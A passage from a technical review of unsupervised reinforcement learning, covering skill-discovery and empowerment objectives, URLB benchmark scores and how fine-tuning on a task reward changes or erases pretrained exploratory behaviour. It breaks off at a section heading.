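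Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) gives still more weight to coverage. It learns to match each transition between states with the skill that produced it. This gives each transition a code, and CIC rewards the agent for spreading these codes out. In the maze test, its paths covered everything, but Xiao and colleagues describe them as chaotic, with different skills mixed together.

METRA, as Xiao and colleagues summarise it, learns a space in which distance reflects the time it takes to get from one state to another, and trains skills to cover that space. For example, two desks on either side of an office wall may be a metre apart but thirty steps apart for a robot that has to use the doors. Unlike a reward based on travel time, mutual information does not account for this distance, so two skills that stop one step apart can be as distinct to a discriminator as two that stop at opposite ends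 of the building.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, SD3, rewards each skill for keeping to states that the others rarely visit, and adds a second reward for exploring within the skill. In a small discrete world, this second reward is roughly

$$r_z^{\text{exp}}(s)\approx\frac{|\mathcal{S}|/2}{N(s,z)+\kappa}$$

where |𝒮| is the number of states, N(s,z) counts this skill's visits to the state and κ is a small constant. A room can thus be new to skill 2 even if skill 3 has been there a thousand times. With no weight on this reward, the skills were distinct but failed to explore the maze. At a weight of 0.08 they explored it, but their paths scattered towards the ends, and the researchers settled on 0.04. These observations come from drawings of trajectories and favour the researchers' own method, so they show a trade-off more clearly than they rank the methods. Of the skill rewards considered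 here, SD3's exploration reward is the most direct attempt to make a single skill explore, though it fades as the counts grow.

### Which policies the skills correspond to

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses what a learner would learn if it maximised I(S;Z) perfectly. The paper describes each policy by its state distribution, the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. For three rooms, this is three numbers that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. If travel takes no time, the robot can achieve every point in the triangle. Staying in the archive is one corner, (1, 0, 0), and dividing the day equally among the rooms is the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In a real environment, some distributions are impossible, and the achievable ones form a smaller shape with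 flat sides and corners.

If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected reward is the sum of the shares of time it spends in each state, weighted by each state's reward. This sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of achievable state distributions, so every reward has an optimal policy at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward. Maximising mutual information gives probability only to policies whose state distributions are as far as possible from the average of all the skills, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove that these lie at corners. Each learned skill is therefore optimal for some task. For example, the archive skill is optimal if the reward is 1 in the archive and 0 elsewhere.

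However, the skills don't cover all the corners. Except in special cases where distances tie exactly, there can be at most as many distinct skills as states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the number of states. With ten states and five actions, there can be up to 9,765,625 corners but at most ten skills. Extra values of the skill variable only duplicate existing skills. The best skill for a new task will therefore often be a suboptimal policy.

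The favourable result concerns the average of the skills. Maximising mutual information also solves a second problem:

$$\max_{p(z)}I(S;Z)=\min_{\rho}\max_{z}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\right)$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The right-hand side is minimised by the distribution ρ whose distance to the farthest policy is smallest. In the three-room example, the centre is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, from every corner. A starting point of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is closer to the first corner but 2 bits from the other two, so its largest distance is greater than the centre's.

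From this, Eysenbach and colleagues derive a sense in which skill learning is the best possible preparation for an unknown task. Given a starting distribution ρ and a reward r, they define the cost of adapting as

$$\min_{\rho^*}\left[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\right]$$

where ρ⁺ is the ideal distribution for the reward and ρ* is the one the agent adopts after adapting. The agent pays for the reward it still misses and for how far it has moved from its starting point. If an adversary picks the reward, the starting point with the lowest cost is the average state distribution of the skills.

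The proof assumes a single, exact step of learning directly in the space of state distributions. A real agent can't take such a step, because it has to collect data, estimate which states its policy visits, and work out which network weights to change. Eysenbach and colleagues call the assumption a "somewhat unrealistic and idealized" picture of how an agent learns a task. Their model also gives every skill its own parameters, whereas in practice all the skills share a network.

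The usual procedure also differs from the theorem in where fine-tuning starts. The optimal starting point is the average of the skills, which the robot can reproduce by drawing a new skill for each episode. An agent fine-tuned from one fixed skill starts at a corner, and every learned skill is as far from the average as any policy can be. In the three-room example, the divergence from one corner to another is infinite, because a robot that never leaves the archive has zero probability of being in the mailroom. Random noise in the actions will eventually get a real robot out, but the theorem does not justify starting from a single skill, especially one chosen at random.

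### Empowerment of a state

Empowerment applies the same measure to actions instead of skills. For a state s, it is the maximum mutual information between the next action A and the next state S′:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}I(S';A\mid s)$$

Empowerment is a maximum across all probability distributions over actions, so it depends on the state and not on what the agent usually does there. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

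A robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. In the open it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it is trapped in a single cell behind a one-way door, every action leaves it there, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

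| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a long, narrow corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Cell behind a one-way door | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The maximum in the formula matters in the corner. If the robot chose its five actions with equal probability there, three would leave it in place, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when the three outcomes are equally likely.

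Randomness that the agent can't control doesn't increase empowerment. In the earlier example of the button and the lamps, the robot gets 1 bit from being able to decide whether a lamp comes on, but nothing from the lamp's colour, because no action selects it. Unlike a novelty reward, empowerment also gives the robot no reason to try the one-way door even once. With γ at 0.99, a robot that stays on open floor has a return of about 232, while one that goes through the door earns 0 from then on.

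Eysenbach and colleagues correctly note that DIAYN's objective can be read as the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are whole skills. The objective increases the information between the agent's choice of skill and the states that follow. However, it doesn't reward a skill for reaching states where many choices remain, so a skill can settle in the closed cell. To produce option-seeking directly, a designer has to use each state's empowerment as the reward for being there.

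### Pretraining on empowerment

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* calculates the empowerment of every cell in a small grid, then trains agents to move towards the cells with the highest values. It then removes this reward and trains the same policies to reach goal cells.

They had to choose how far ahead to look. One step misses most of the layout, as the corridor and the corner in the table show. At 32 steps the robot can get from almost anywhere to almost anywhere else, so nearly all cells have the same value and the agent has nothing to climb towards. Their solution, discounted empowerment, adds up all the horizons and gives longer ones less weight:

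$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^{k}\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

where the term for k measures control over k + 1 steps, λ is 0.95 and H is 32. For open floor the first two terms add up to 2.32 + 0.95 × 3.70, or about 5.84, compared with 4.04 for the corner. In the tests, discounted empowerment worked better than any fixed horizon they tried, and the exact value of λ made little difference.

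How much pretraining helped depended heavily on the learning algorithm. It helped most with REINFORCE, which has no critic and makes actions more likely when a high return follows them, and with a basic actor-critic agent. The researchers fine-tuned each of these on every possible goal separately, for 835 runs per algorithm. They tested two more advanced algorithms, PPO and DQN, on images that showed both the agent and a randomly placed goal. Pretraining did not clearly improve PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes per update. It made DQN, which learns action values and derives its behaviour from them, learn somewhat faster and reach a better final result, but the gain was small compared with that for REINFORCE. The researchers suggest that empowerment makes learning less noisy, which helps least when the algorithm already keeps noise low. Pretraining also helped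 REINFORCE in a grid where the agent slipped sideways on 20 percent of its moves.

REINFORCE was run without a critic, so leftover value estimates cannot explain its result, and whatever helped must have been in the policy network. The study also compared two kinds of pretrained policy. The first chose its actions to attain the maximum in the empowerment formula at its current cell, without heading anywhere in particular. The second headed for cells with high empowerment. Both learned new goals faster than an untrained agent, and the second was faster than the first. The geometric argument would favour the first policy if it were applied to actions instead of skills. The study leaves open whether the argument holds for a policy without a skill variable, and results from a single grid are weak evidence either way.

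These results don't show whether the agents kept seeking options after fine-tuning, because the study reports only returns and not the empowerment of the cells the agents passed through. Measuring that would have taken little extra work, since the software had already assigned a value to every cell. Separating the runs by goal location would also have helped. An agent that starts out heading for the open middle of the grid is already near any goal there, so it could learn to reach that goal quickly even without a lasting preference for open space. If the goal is in a corner, such a preference would show up as a detour or a delay in settling in the corner.

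To keep agents exploring, the researchers penalised policies whose actions became too predictable, and they kept this penalty during fine-tuning. Some of the randomness in the fine-tuned agents therefore came from an incentive they still had, which agents trained from scratch under the same penalty would share.

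## Benchmark results after the intrinsic reward is replaced by a task reward

Most published evidence on agents whose intrinsic reward has been removed comes from one procedure, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) of Laskin and colleagues, and almost all of it consists of task scores. In half of the original comparisons, scores stayed flat or fell as pretraining grew longer. An agent that kept exploring instead of doing the task would score lower, but several more ordinary faults would have the same effect.

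### The procedure in detail

The walker is the easiest of URLB's three simulated bodies because it moves only within a vertical plane. The quadruped moves in three dimensions and has to stand, walk, run and jump. The arm has a three-fingered gripper and has to reach four positions.

Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods. ICM, RND and disagreement give reward for prediction error or uncertainty, APT and Proto-RL give reward for state entropy, and DIAYN, APS and SMM (a version of Lee and colleagues' state marginal matching with skills) learn skills. Earlier papers had paired these rewards with different learning algorithms, which made their results hard to compare, so URLB uses the same algorithm for all eight. Laskin and colleagues ran each method both with the body's coordinates as input ("from states") and with camera images ("from pixels").

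The software saves each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of pretraining. Each saved agent then gets the usual 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task. With ten random seeds per combination, this comes to about 7,700 runs. The agent updates its networks every second step, so when it learns from states, it makes about 50,000 updates during fine-tuning, after up to a million during pretraining.

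The published pseudocode copies the actor, critic and encoder into the new agent for all eight methods, including the skill learners. When the observations are states, the default is to use the coordinates directly, without an encoder, so most of what remains from pretraining must be in the actor and critic. Released code can differ from pseudocode, so attributing a leftover behaviour to the critic requires checking how much of the critic the code copies.

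The normalised score is the task reward after fine-tuning as a percentage of what the same algorithm earns after 2 million steps of ordinary training on that task. If ordinary training earns 900 and the pretrained agent earns 450, the score is 50 percent. Laskin and colleagues would consider the benchmark solved if scores were close to 100 percent.

### The scores in 2021

The best methods reached 40 to 70 percent. When learning from states, an agent that started with random weights and had the same 100,000 steps of task training did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. Starting with random weights hurt more when learning from pixels, which Laskin and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining helps partly by teaching the agent to interpret images. Most methods scored 20 to 50 percent lower from pixels than from states.

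With state inputs, agents starting from random weights did better with the walker than with the quadruped. Without pretraining, the walker scored 899 for standing and 748 for walking, which left little room for improvement. The quadruped scored only 392 and 229 on the same tasks, and 2 million steps of pretraining with RND raised these scores to 804 and 826. The paper names APT and Proto-RL as the leading methods with state inputs, although its results table shows RND ahead of APT on all four quadruped tasks.

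Laskin and colleagues also report that the skill-discovery methods lagged and that none had the best average on any task. This can only refer to long pretraining, because after 100,000 steps one of these methods, APS, had the highest score from states on eight of the twelve tasks, including all four quadruped tasks. On quadruped walking, it scored 664 and the next best method scored 265.

They attribute the lag to skill variables that were too small. DIAYN's skill variable has 16 possible values, and its discriminator can most easily tell the 16 behaviours apart if the agent lies on the ground in a different position for each. Older tests hid this problem by ending the episode when the agent fell over, which gave the agent some information about the task. URLB's episodes have a fixed length, so a fallen walker can keep collecting intrinsic reward. If this is right, many of the pretrained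 skills had little to do with exploring, and fine-tuning first had to teach the agent to get up.

### Longer pretraining

Laskin and colleagues expected agents to learn tasks faster the longer they had pretrained. This did not happen in 9 of 18 comparisons, which they call potentially the biggest drawback of current methods. The comparisons cover three families of methods, three bodies and two kinds of input. Each one averages over the body's four tasks and the two or three methods in the family, which hides much of the variation between tasks and methods. The table below gives the average reward over each body's four tasks, with states as input, for the methods that reward novelty or coverage most directly.

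| Method | Quadruped, after 100,000 steps | Quadruped, after 2 million | Arm, after 100,000 steps | Arm, after 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 265 | 203 | 146 | 120 |
| Disagreement | 286 | 673 | 145 | 128 |
| RND | 315 | 671 | 148 | 113 |
| APT | 307 | 464 | 144 | 113 |

Without pretraining, the average scores are 254 for the quadruped and 100 for the arm. On the quadruped, Disagreement and RND more than doubled their scores with longer pretraining, while ICM, from the same family, fell below the score without pretraining. On the arm, all four methods declined, with APS falling furthest, from 165 to 84. Longer pretraining therefore does not always lower scores, and any explanation of its effect has to account for the difference between the two bodies.

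### Possible causes of the decline

A lasting tendency to explore should do the most damage on tasks that require staying put. The arm collects reward while its hand is near the target, so it loses reward whenever it wanders off, and scores decline most consistently on the arm. Other results on the arm fit this explanation less well. Proto-RL rewards coverage much as APT does, yet its scores rose on at least three of the four arm tasks (from 82 to 113, 110 to 124 and 116 to 135), though these gains are roughly the size of the standard errors. DIAYN gives a skill little reason to explore once it is recognisable, yet its score fell from 59 to 19 on one of the arm tasks.

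The final pretrained policy may also be a poor place to start. As Lee and colleagues argued, a training run can cover a whole environment while its final policy covers very little of it. Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, saw this in two-dimensional mazes. After 500,000 steps, RND had visited about as much of the maze as the skill methods had, but its final policy mostly stayed close to a single path. In URLB, such an agent starts fine-tuning with one route, a little random noise and an empty buffer, so it will learn quickly only if the route passes near the target.

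However, luck of this kind should raise some scores and lower others. To lower nearly all the arm scores, longer pretraining would have to push the arm towards the same sort of bad position each time. This is possible because an arm can lock up, and Laskin and colleagues included the arm partly to test whether agents could avoid locking it.

Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, where a network trained for a long time on changing targets learns new ones more slowly than a fresh network would. Most intrinsic rewards change throughout pretraining, so 2 million steps might well have this effect. But the quadruped agents went through as many updates, and with RND and disagreement they learned their tasks far better after 2 million steps than after 100,000. If loss of plasticity is the cause, something about the arm must make it much worse.

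The paper's worst results came after only 100,000 steps of pretraining. APT agents learning from pixels earned 0, 0, 0 and 3 on the four arm tasks, while agents with no pretraining earned between 23 and 40. Agents pretrained with the same reward but learning from states averaged 144. The failure happened early and involved learning from images, so neither network degradation over long training nor novelty-seeking is enough to explain it.

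Laskin and colleagues suspect that better fine-tuning could solve part of the problem, especially for skill methods. There is some evidence that the fine-tuning method matters. Instead of fine-tuning a random skill, Xiao and colleagues estimated every skill's task reward during the first 4,000 steps and kept the best one. On the quadruped, this improved standing, walking and running but slightly worsened jumping, perhaps because the skill that looks best early on is not always the one that can improve most. Training a controller to switch between skills did worse than choosing a skill at random, and they think 100,000 steps were too few to train it.

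These experiments used only one length of pretraining, so they don't show that a better recipe would remove the decline. A poor recipe also isn't quite an alternative to the other explanations. If the same recipe works after 100,000 steps of pretraining and fails after 2 million, the weights have changed in some way that still needs to be explained.

Some fairly simple experiments would help to separate the causes:

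- An experimenter could train a fresh actor and critic to reproduce the outputs of the pretrained ones. The copy would behave in the same way and hold the same value estimates, but in newly trained weights. If it learned the task faster than the original, the old networks had become hard to train. If both were equally slow, the fault would lie in the behaviour or the value estimates.
- Replacing only the critic with a fresh one would then test whether old value estimates were holding the agent back.
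- Fine-tuning agents saved at 1.90, 1.95 and 2 million steps would show how much depends on where the run happened to stop.
- To detect lasting exploration, someone has to record where the hand goes late in fine-tuning, after it has reached the target many times. Agents with longer pretraining should leave the target more often, and the time they spend away should account for the reward they lose.

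### An experiment in which longer exploration helped

Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration*, found the opposite trend on the simulated half cheetah. They used a disagreement reward, but a generator network produced their 32 forward models, so they didn't have to train each one separately.

They trained a policy on this reward for 10,000 steps and copied it into a new agent. The new agent acted for another 10,000 steps without learning, to fill its buffer, and then trained on the task reward up to 1 million steps. It learned faster than a baseline agent that had filled its buffer with random actions. Agents prepared with ICM, with disagreement and with a third reward based on information gain also learned faster than the baseline, but by a smaller margin. When they varied the exploration phase between 2,000 and 10,000 steps, longer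 phases helped more, though even 2,000 steps gave some improvement over the baseline.

This doesn't contradict URLB, because the longest exploration phase here is a tenth of URLB's shortest one. Performance might rise over the first tens of thousands of steps and fall much later, as it may have done on the arm. This pattern can't be a general rule, since the quadruped with RND was still far better after 2 million steps than after 100,000. The task matters too. The half cheetah is rewarded for running fast, and an untrained forward model's predictions are probably most uncertain when the robot moves fast, so exploring would have been good practice.

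The agents also had advantages that URLB removes. They started task training with 10,000 steps of varied experience in the buffer, and they had ten times as long to learn. Their learning algorithm, SAC, rewards some randomness in the agent's actions throughout training, so part of any later exploration was directly rewarded. Ratzlaff and colleagues repeated the test without the phase that fills the buffer, and the pretrained policies still performed better than the ordinary agent. But the ordinary agent performed much worse without its random start, which made it a weak baseline. A pretrained policy also gathers better data from its first step, so even this version does not separate the value of the weights from that of the experience they collect.

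### Scores since 2021

URLB's protocol is still in use, and the ranking of methods has changed. Xiao and colleagues compared 13 methods using state inputs after 2 million steps of pretraining, with ten seeds each. They report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. Their method, SD3, reached 77 percent, BeCL and CIC both reached 75 percent, and APT reached 68 percent. BeCL trains skills by comparing states from the same skill with states from other skills.

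The three leading methods all learn skills, so the finding that skill methods perform worse no longer holds in general. It still holds for DIAYN, which scored between 12 and 21 on the arm tasks. SD3 and CIC both add a strong incentive to visit new states, but METRA is also designed for state coverage and reached only 61 percent, so coverage alone doesn't explain the ranking.

Ying and colleagues instead changed the kind of policy the agent saves. URLB's actor outputs one action for each state, while theirs is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing random noise in several steps, so it can represent several quite different actions for the same state. It learns to imitate everything in the replay buffer while a simpler policy explores, so the saved policy reflects the behaviour of the whole run more than its final route. Of the methods whose maze paths they drew, theirs produced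 the most varied paths.

They fine-tune it with a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. For a fixed set of action values Q, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{pre}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

where π_pre is the pretrained policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the office robot's pretrained policy is equally likely to turn into the archive or the mailroom, and the mailroom's value is higher by 0.1. With β at 0.1, the mailroom becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely, so the robot still turns into the archive 27 percent of the time. With β at 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and visits to the archive practically stop. Exploration that survives under this penalty is therefore no evidence of a drive, since the training objective itself protects it.

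On URLB's tasks plus four for a one-legged hopper, the diffusion policy did better overall than the pure exploration methods and about as well as CIC. It was strongest on the quadruped, with 921 for standing and 750 for walking, but scored below plain RND on the walker's run and flip tasks. When Ying and colleagues pretrained it with RND's reward only, it still beat ordinary RND on all four quadruped tasks. Because the reward was the same and the saved policy was more varied, this supports the idea that RND's final policy is a poor starting point for fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning algorithm also differed, and replacing one part of it with an alternative lowered the scores, so the gain may come partly from that algorithm.

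Comparisons between papers need care. The table gives the average over the four quadruped tasks for methods that appear in more than one paper. All results use state observations, with 2 million steps of pretraining and 100,000 of fine-tuning.

| Method | Laskin and colleagues | Ying and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 671 | 599 | 605 |
| Disagreement | 673 | 433 | 458 |
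| CIC | – | 621 | 583 |
| BeCL | – | 582 | 720 |

Disagreement's score is about a third lower in the later papers than in the original, although the procedure is nominally the same. BeCL scores below CIC in one paper and far above it in the other. These discrepancies are much larger than the two percentage points that separate SD3 from the methods closest to it, so the ranking of the leading methods means little. Both 2025 papers report fine-tuning only after 2 million steps of pretraining, so the puzzle about longer pretraining remains unresolved.

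### Why task return cannot settle the question

Task return counts only reward, so it can't distinguish an agent that is still exploring from one that is clumsy. Suppose the office robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, and γ is 0.99. If it delivers the parcel in 10 steps, its return is 0.904. If it first spends 10 steps looking round the archive, its return is 0.818. The return is also 0.818 if the robot ignores the archive but spends 10 extra steps fumbling with the mailroom door.

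An agent can earn a high return while still exploring if exploring doesn't reduce its reward. For example, if a task rewards only an upright posture, a simulated quadruped could walk around and still get nearly the maximum score for standing. A final score also doesn't show when an agent explored. An agent might explore for the first 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, find the target that way and then stop, so its final score would be higher because of exploration it no longer does.

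Pretraining can have lasting effects that are unrelated to a disposition. Xiao and colleagues added random noise during pretraining and removed it for fine-tuning. On the walker and quadruped tasks, CIC agents then earned on average 72 percent of their normal score, and SD3 agents 86 percent, most likely because they had learned worse skills during pretraining. A lower score after longer pretraining could also be due to worse skills.

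When an agent's return is close to the maximum, we can limit how often it could be exploring in ways that lower return. If the robot averages 0.900 per delivery, it can be making the archive detour on at most about 5 percent of its trips, even if detours explain the whole shortfall. URLB's agents are too far below the reference score for this to work. They reach 77 percent of it, and poor balance could explain the gap as easily as regular excursions could.

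The benchmark also offers few chances to observe a lasting drive. Fine-tuning uses the same body and simulated surroundings as the 2 million steps of pretraining. The agent meets no new objects or rooms, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would find new ways to explore in a new situation. Laskin and colleagues considered judging agents by the variety of the data they collect, but decided that a measure general enough for every method and environment would be hard to produce. A study of persistence doesn't need such a general measure. For the arm, a record of the hand's position at every step of fine-tuning would be enough.

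## How fine-tuning changes the pretrained policy

It helps to examine the policy during fine-tuning because final scores can't show whether an agent is still exploring. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how long a pretrained preference should last when it reduces task reward. Real agents deviate from this estimate mainly because the same weights control behaviour in many situations, and because the agent acts on value estimates that can be badly wrong just after the reward changes.

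### How fast a costly preference fades

Suppose the office robot comes to a junction where it can wander into the archive or go straight to its goal. After pretraining, its probability of wandering, p, is 0.98. Its policy is a softmax, which gives each action a score and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. To keep the algebra short, the score for going to the goal stays at 0, and only the score for wandering, u, can change. Then

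$$p=\frac{e^{u}}{1+e^{u}},\qquad u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so u is the log-odds of wandering. At p = 0.98 the odds are 49 to 1 and u is 3.89.

Let D be the task-reward gap, meaning how much more task return the robot can expect from going to the goal than from wandering. Its expected return at the junction is then the return for going to the goal minus pD. A small increase in u raises p by p(1−p) times as much, which lowers the expected return by p(1−p)D times as much. With learning rate η, each training step therefore changes the log-odds by

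$$\Delta u=-\eta\,p(1-p)\,D$$

Adding up these changes until p reaches 0.5 gives the number of steps

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\eta D}\left(e^{u_0}-e^{-u_0}+2u_0\right)$$

where u₀ is the log-odds at the start. For u₀ = 3.89 the bracket is 49 − 0.02 + 7.78, or about 56.8. With η at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Task-reward gap D | What wandering costs the robot | Steps until p falls from 0.98 to 0.5 |
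|---|---|---|
| 1 | A whole delivery worth 1 | about 570 |
| 0.086 | Delivering after 20 steps instead of 10, with γ at 0.99 | about 6,600 |
| 0.01 | Roughly one extra step | about 57,000 |
| 0 | Nothing | never |

The preference fades slowly at first because a robot that nearly always wanders rarely tries the alternative. With D at 1, p takes about 435 of the 570 steps to fall from 0.98 to 0.9. A stronger initial preference therefore lasts much longer. If pretraining had left p at 0.999, reaching 0.5 would take about 10,000 steps, even though the robot would behave almost the same at the start.

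This illustration assumes exact gradients and a known, constant gap D. A real agent has to estimate D from a limited number of noisy attempts. When D is 0, noisy updates cancel only on average, so the log-odds drift at random. Some algorithms also add a reward for acting unpredictably, which pulls p towards 0.5 whatever the task. Many agents use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so a gap a hundred times smaller doesn't necessarily take a hundred times longer to have its effect. The step counts therefore don't predict how long any benchmark agent will take.

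The formula distinguishes two of the explanations for the robot's detours. If D is zero, or too small for the training time available, wandering persists as a leftover tendency. If the task rewards looking into rooms, D is negative, training increases p, and the detours are useful exploration. The formula cannot account for a lasting drive, because any positive D eventually removes the preference. A lasting drive would have to depend on something the formula omits, such as situations that fine-tuning never reaches.

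### Shared weights

The last row of the table assumes that the junction has its own score, which nothing else can alter. In a neural network, learning in one state also changes behaviour in others.

Give the robot two junctions. At the first, on the way to the mailroom, wandering costs reward. At the second, in the east wing, it costs nothing. The robot sees a single number o, which is c at the first junction and −c at the second, and its log-odds of wandering are

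$$u=w\,o+b$$

where w and b are the only weights. Suppose pretraining has set w to 0 and b to 3.89, so p is 0.98 at both junctions. Only the first junction produces a gradient. If an update there changes b by some amount g, it changes w by c·g. The log-odds then change by (1 + c²)g at the first junction and by (1 − c²)g at the second.

With c at 0.5, the logit for wandering changes 60 percent as much at the second junction as at the first. When p reaches 0.5 at the first junction, it has fallen to about 0.83 at the second, even though wandering there never reduced task reward. With c at 1, p does not change at the second junction, and with c at 2, it rises to about 0.998. So where wandering has no effect on task reward, it may become less likely, stay the same or become more likely, depending on how the network represents the two junctions.

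Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, trained a policy with these two weights in a small test world. The agent has to walk right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Each step in the correct direction earns a reward of 1, and each wrong step earns −1. The observation is −c on the way out and c on the way back. The researchers first trained the policy on the return trip alone, then fine-tuned it on the whole task.

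A policy can solve the return trip by relying on w, which distinguishes the two directions, or on b, which affects both equally. If it relies on b, learning to walk right on the way out also undoes walking left on the way back. Smaller values of c led to more reliance on b and more forgetting, as Wołczyk and colleagues predicted. Putting the apple farther away also increased forgetting, because the agent rarely reached it early in training and so got little practice at the return trip.

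Such a loss can also be permanent. In another of their examples, a single parameter θ controls both the chance of moving from the first of two states to the second and the chance of staying in the second. The agent earns 1 for each step that moves it to the second state or keeps it there, 0 for staying in the first, and −1 for falling back. At the pretrained value, θ = 0, the agent never reaches the second state, but it would stay there for good if it did. Raising θ a little gets the agent to the second state more often but also makes it fall back. Training therefore stops at θ = 0.11 with a return of 2.22, although θ = 1 would give a return of 10.

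### Forgetting places the agent has not reached yet

Wołczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger networks. They divide a task's states into CLOSE states, which the agent can easily reach from the start, and FAR states, which it can reach only after some learning on the CLOSE ones. While the agent is being fine-tuned on the CLOSE states, its performance on the FAR states can collapse before it reaches them. In all three of their main tests, the pretraining used expert demonstrations or task reward. The results therefore show how fine-tuning can erase behaviour in general, but applying them to exploration learned without a task is an inference.

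In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. After pretraining on the last two stages, the policy succeeded at them 100 percent of the time. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on the whole sequence, its success rate on the last stage had dropped to 0, although it still gave high probability to some of the right actions there. A policy can thus stop completing a task that requires many correct actions in a row while retaining much of what it learned about that task.

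After 500,000 steps, the original actions had become unlikely throughout the last stage. When the arm later relearned this stage, the probabilities of those actions did not return to their old values, so the arm had found a different solution. Similarly, if a robot stops looking into rooms and starts again late in fine-tuning, pretraining may have contributed little to the new exploratory behaviour.

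In one Montezuma's Revenge experiment, an agent trained from the seventh room onward and was then fine-tuned from the beginning of the game. Both phases combined the game's own reward with an RND exploration bonus. The agent's success rate in the seventh room fell while it was learning the earlier rooms. The success rate began to recover only when the agent started reaching the seventh room, after about 20 million steps, and never returned to its earlier level. An exploration bonus therefore does not by itself prevent this kind of forgetting.

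In NetHack, a dungeon game with new levels in every run, a policy pretrained to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps scored over 5,000 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. One skill it lost was solving the box-pushing puzzles on the Sokoban levels, which earns no immediate reward but gives access to equipment that matters later. Other strategies earned rewards sooner. The benefits of keeping options open are often delayed too, so fine-tuning may weaken that behaviour for the same reason.

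Several methods reduced the forgetting:

- Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy.
- Behavioural cloning, as used here, keeps a set of states from before fine-tuning and trains the network to go on acting in them as it did.
- Kickstarting also trains the network to match the pretrained policy, but in the states that the agent visits during fine-tuning.
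- Episodic memory keeps experience from pretraining in the replay buffer.

With behavioural cloning, the robot arm completed all four stages 80 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning barely outperformed training from scratch. In NetHack, kickstarting raised the score to over 10,000. But it failed in the other two tests, where the early states were new to the agent, because it also preserved the pretrained policy's useless behaviour in those states. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that retained their earlier skills visited more rooms than agents given ordinary fine-tuning.

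The office robot's behaviour can therefore change without a change in its preferences. Suppose pretraining taught the robot to open a stiff door to the east wing, and its deliveries then keep it near the mailroom for months. If fine-tuning leaves it unable to push the door open, it will stop visiting the wing whether or not it would still choose to go there. An experimenter could prop the door open and see whether the visits resume.

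### What remained after 10,000 steps

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured most directly how much exploration remains after the switch to a task reward, in *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference*. They pretrained a simulated quadruped with RND under the URLB protocol, fine-tuned it on each of the four tasks, and kept computing the RND reward without training on it. They divided this intrinsic return by its average during pretraining, so a value of 1 means that the agent still receives as much novelty reward as it did on average in pretraining.

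The values are from 10,000 steps into the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, when the intrinsic return had dropped the most. The agents still earned 0.46 of their pretraining return when learning to walk, 0.55 when learning to jump, 0.59 when learning to run and 0.74 when learning to stand. Each figure is based on three random seeds and has no error bars.

By then the networks had probably received only about 3,000 updates. The settings list 4,000 seed frames, which usually means experience the agent collects before its first update, and then one update for every two steps.

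Zhao and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the policy itself, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned policy's actions and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained policy. The divergence was 18.9 for walking, 17.5 for jumping, 18.9 for running and 18.3 for standing. The paper's text describes these figures as averages over the whole of fine-tuning, but the caption describes them as the change at 10,000 steps.

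By a rough conversion, a divergence of 18.3 is a large change in the quadruped's actions. If each policy is a normal distribution around its mean action, with the standard deviation of 0.2 listed in the settings for exploration noise, the two means are about 1.2 apart. This is a typical difference of 0.35 in each of the 12 motor commands, which range from −1 to 1.

Fine-tuning changed the policy's actions about as much for standing as for walking, yet the agent kept far more of its intrinsic return when learning to stand. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to how much exploration remains. The difference between the tasks fits the earlier calculation, because a quadruped can stay upright while it moves around and so loses little task reward by exploring when the task is to stand. With four tasks and three seeds each, though, the ordering could easily have another cause.

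### The missing comparison

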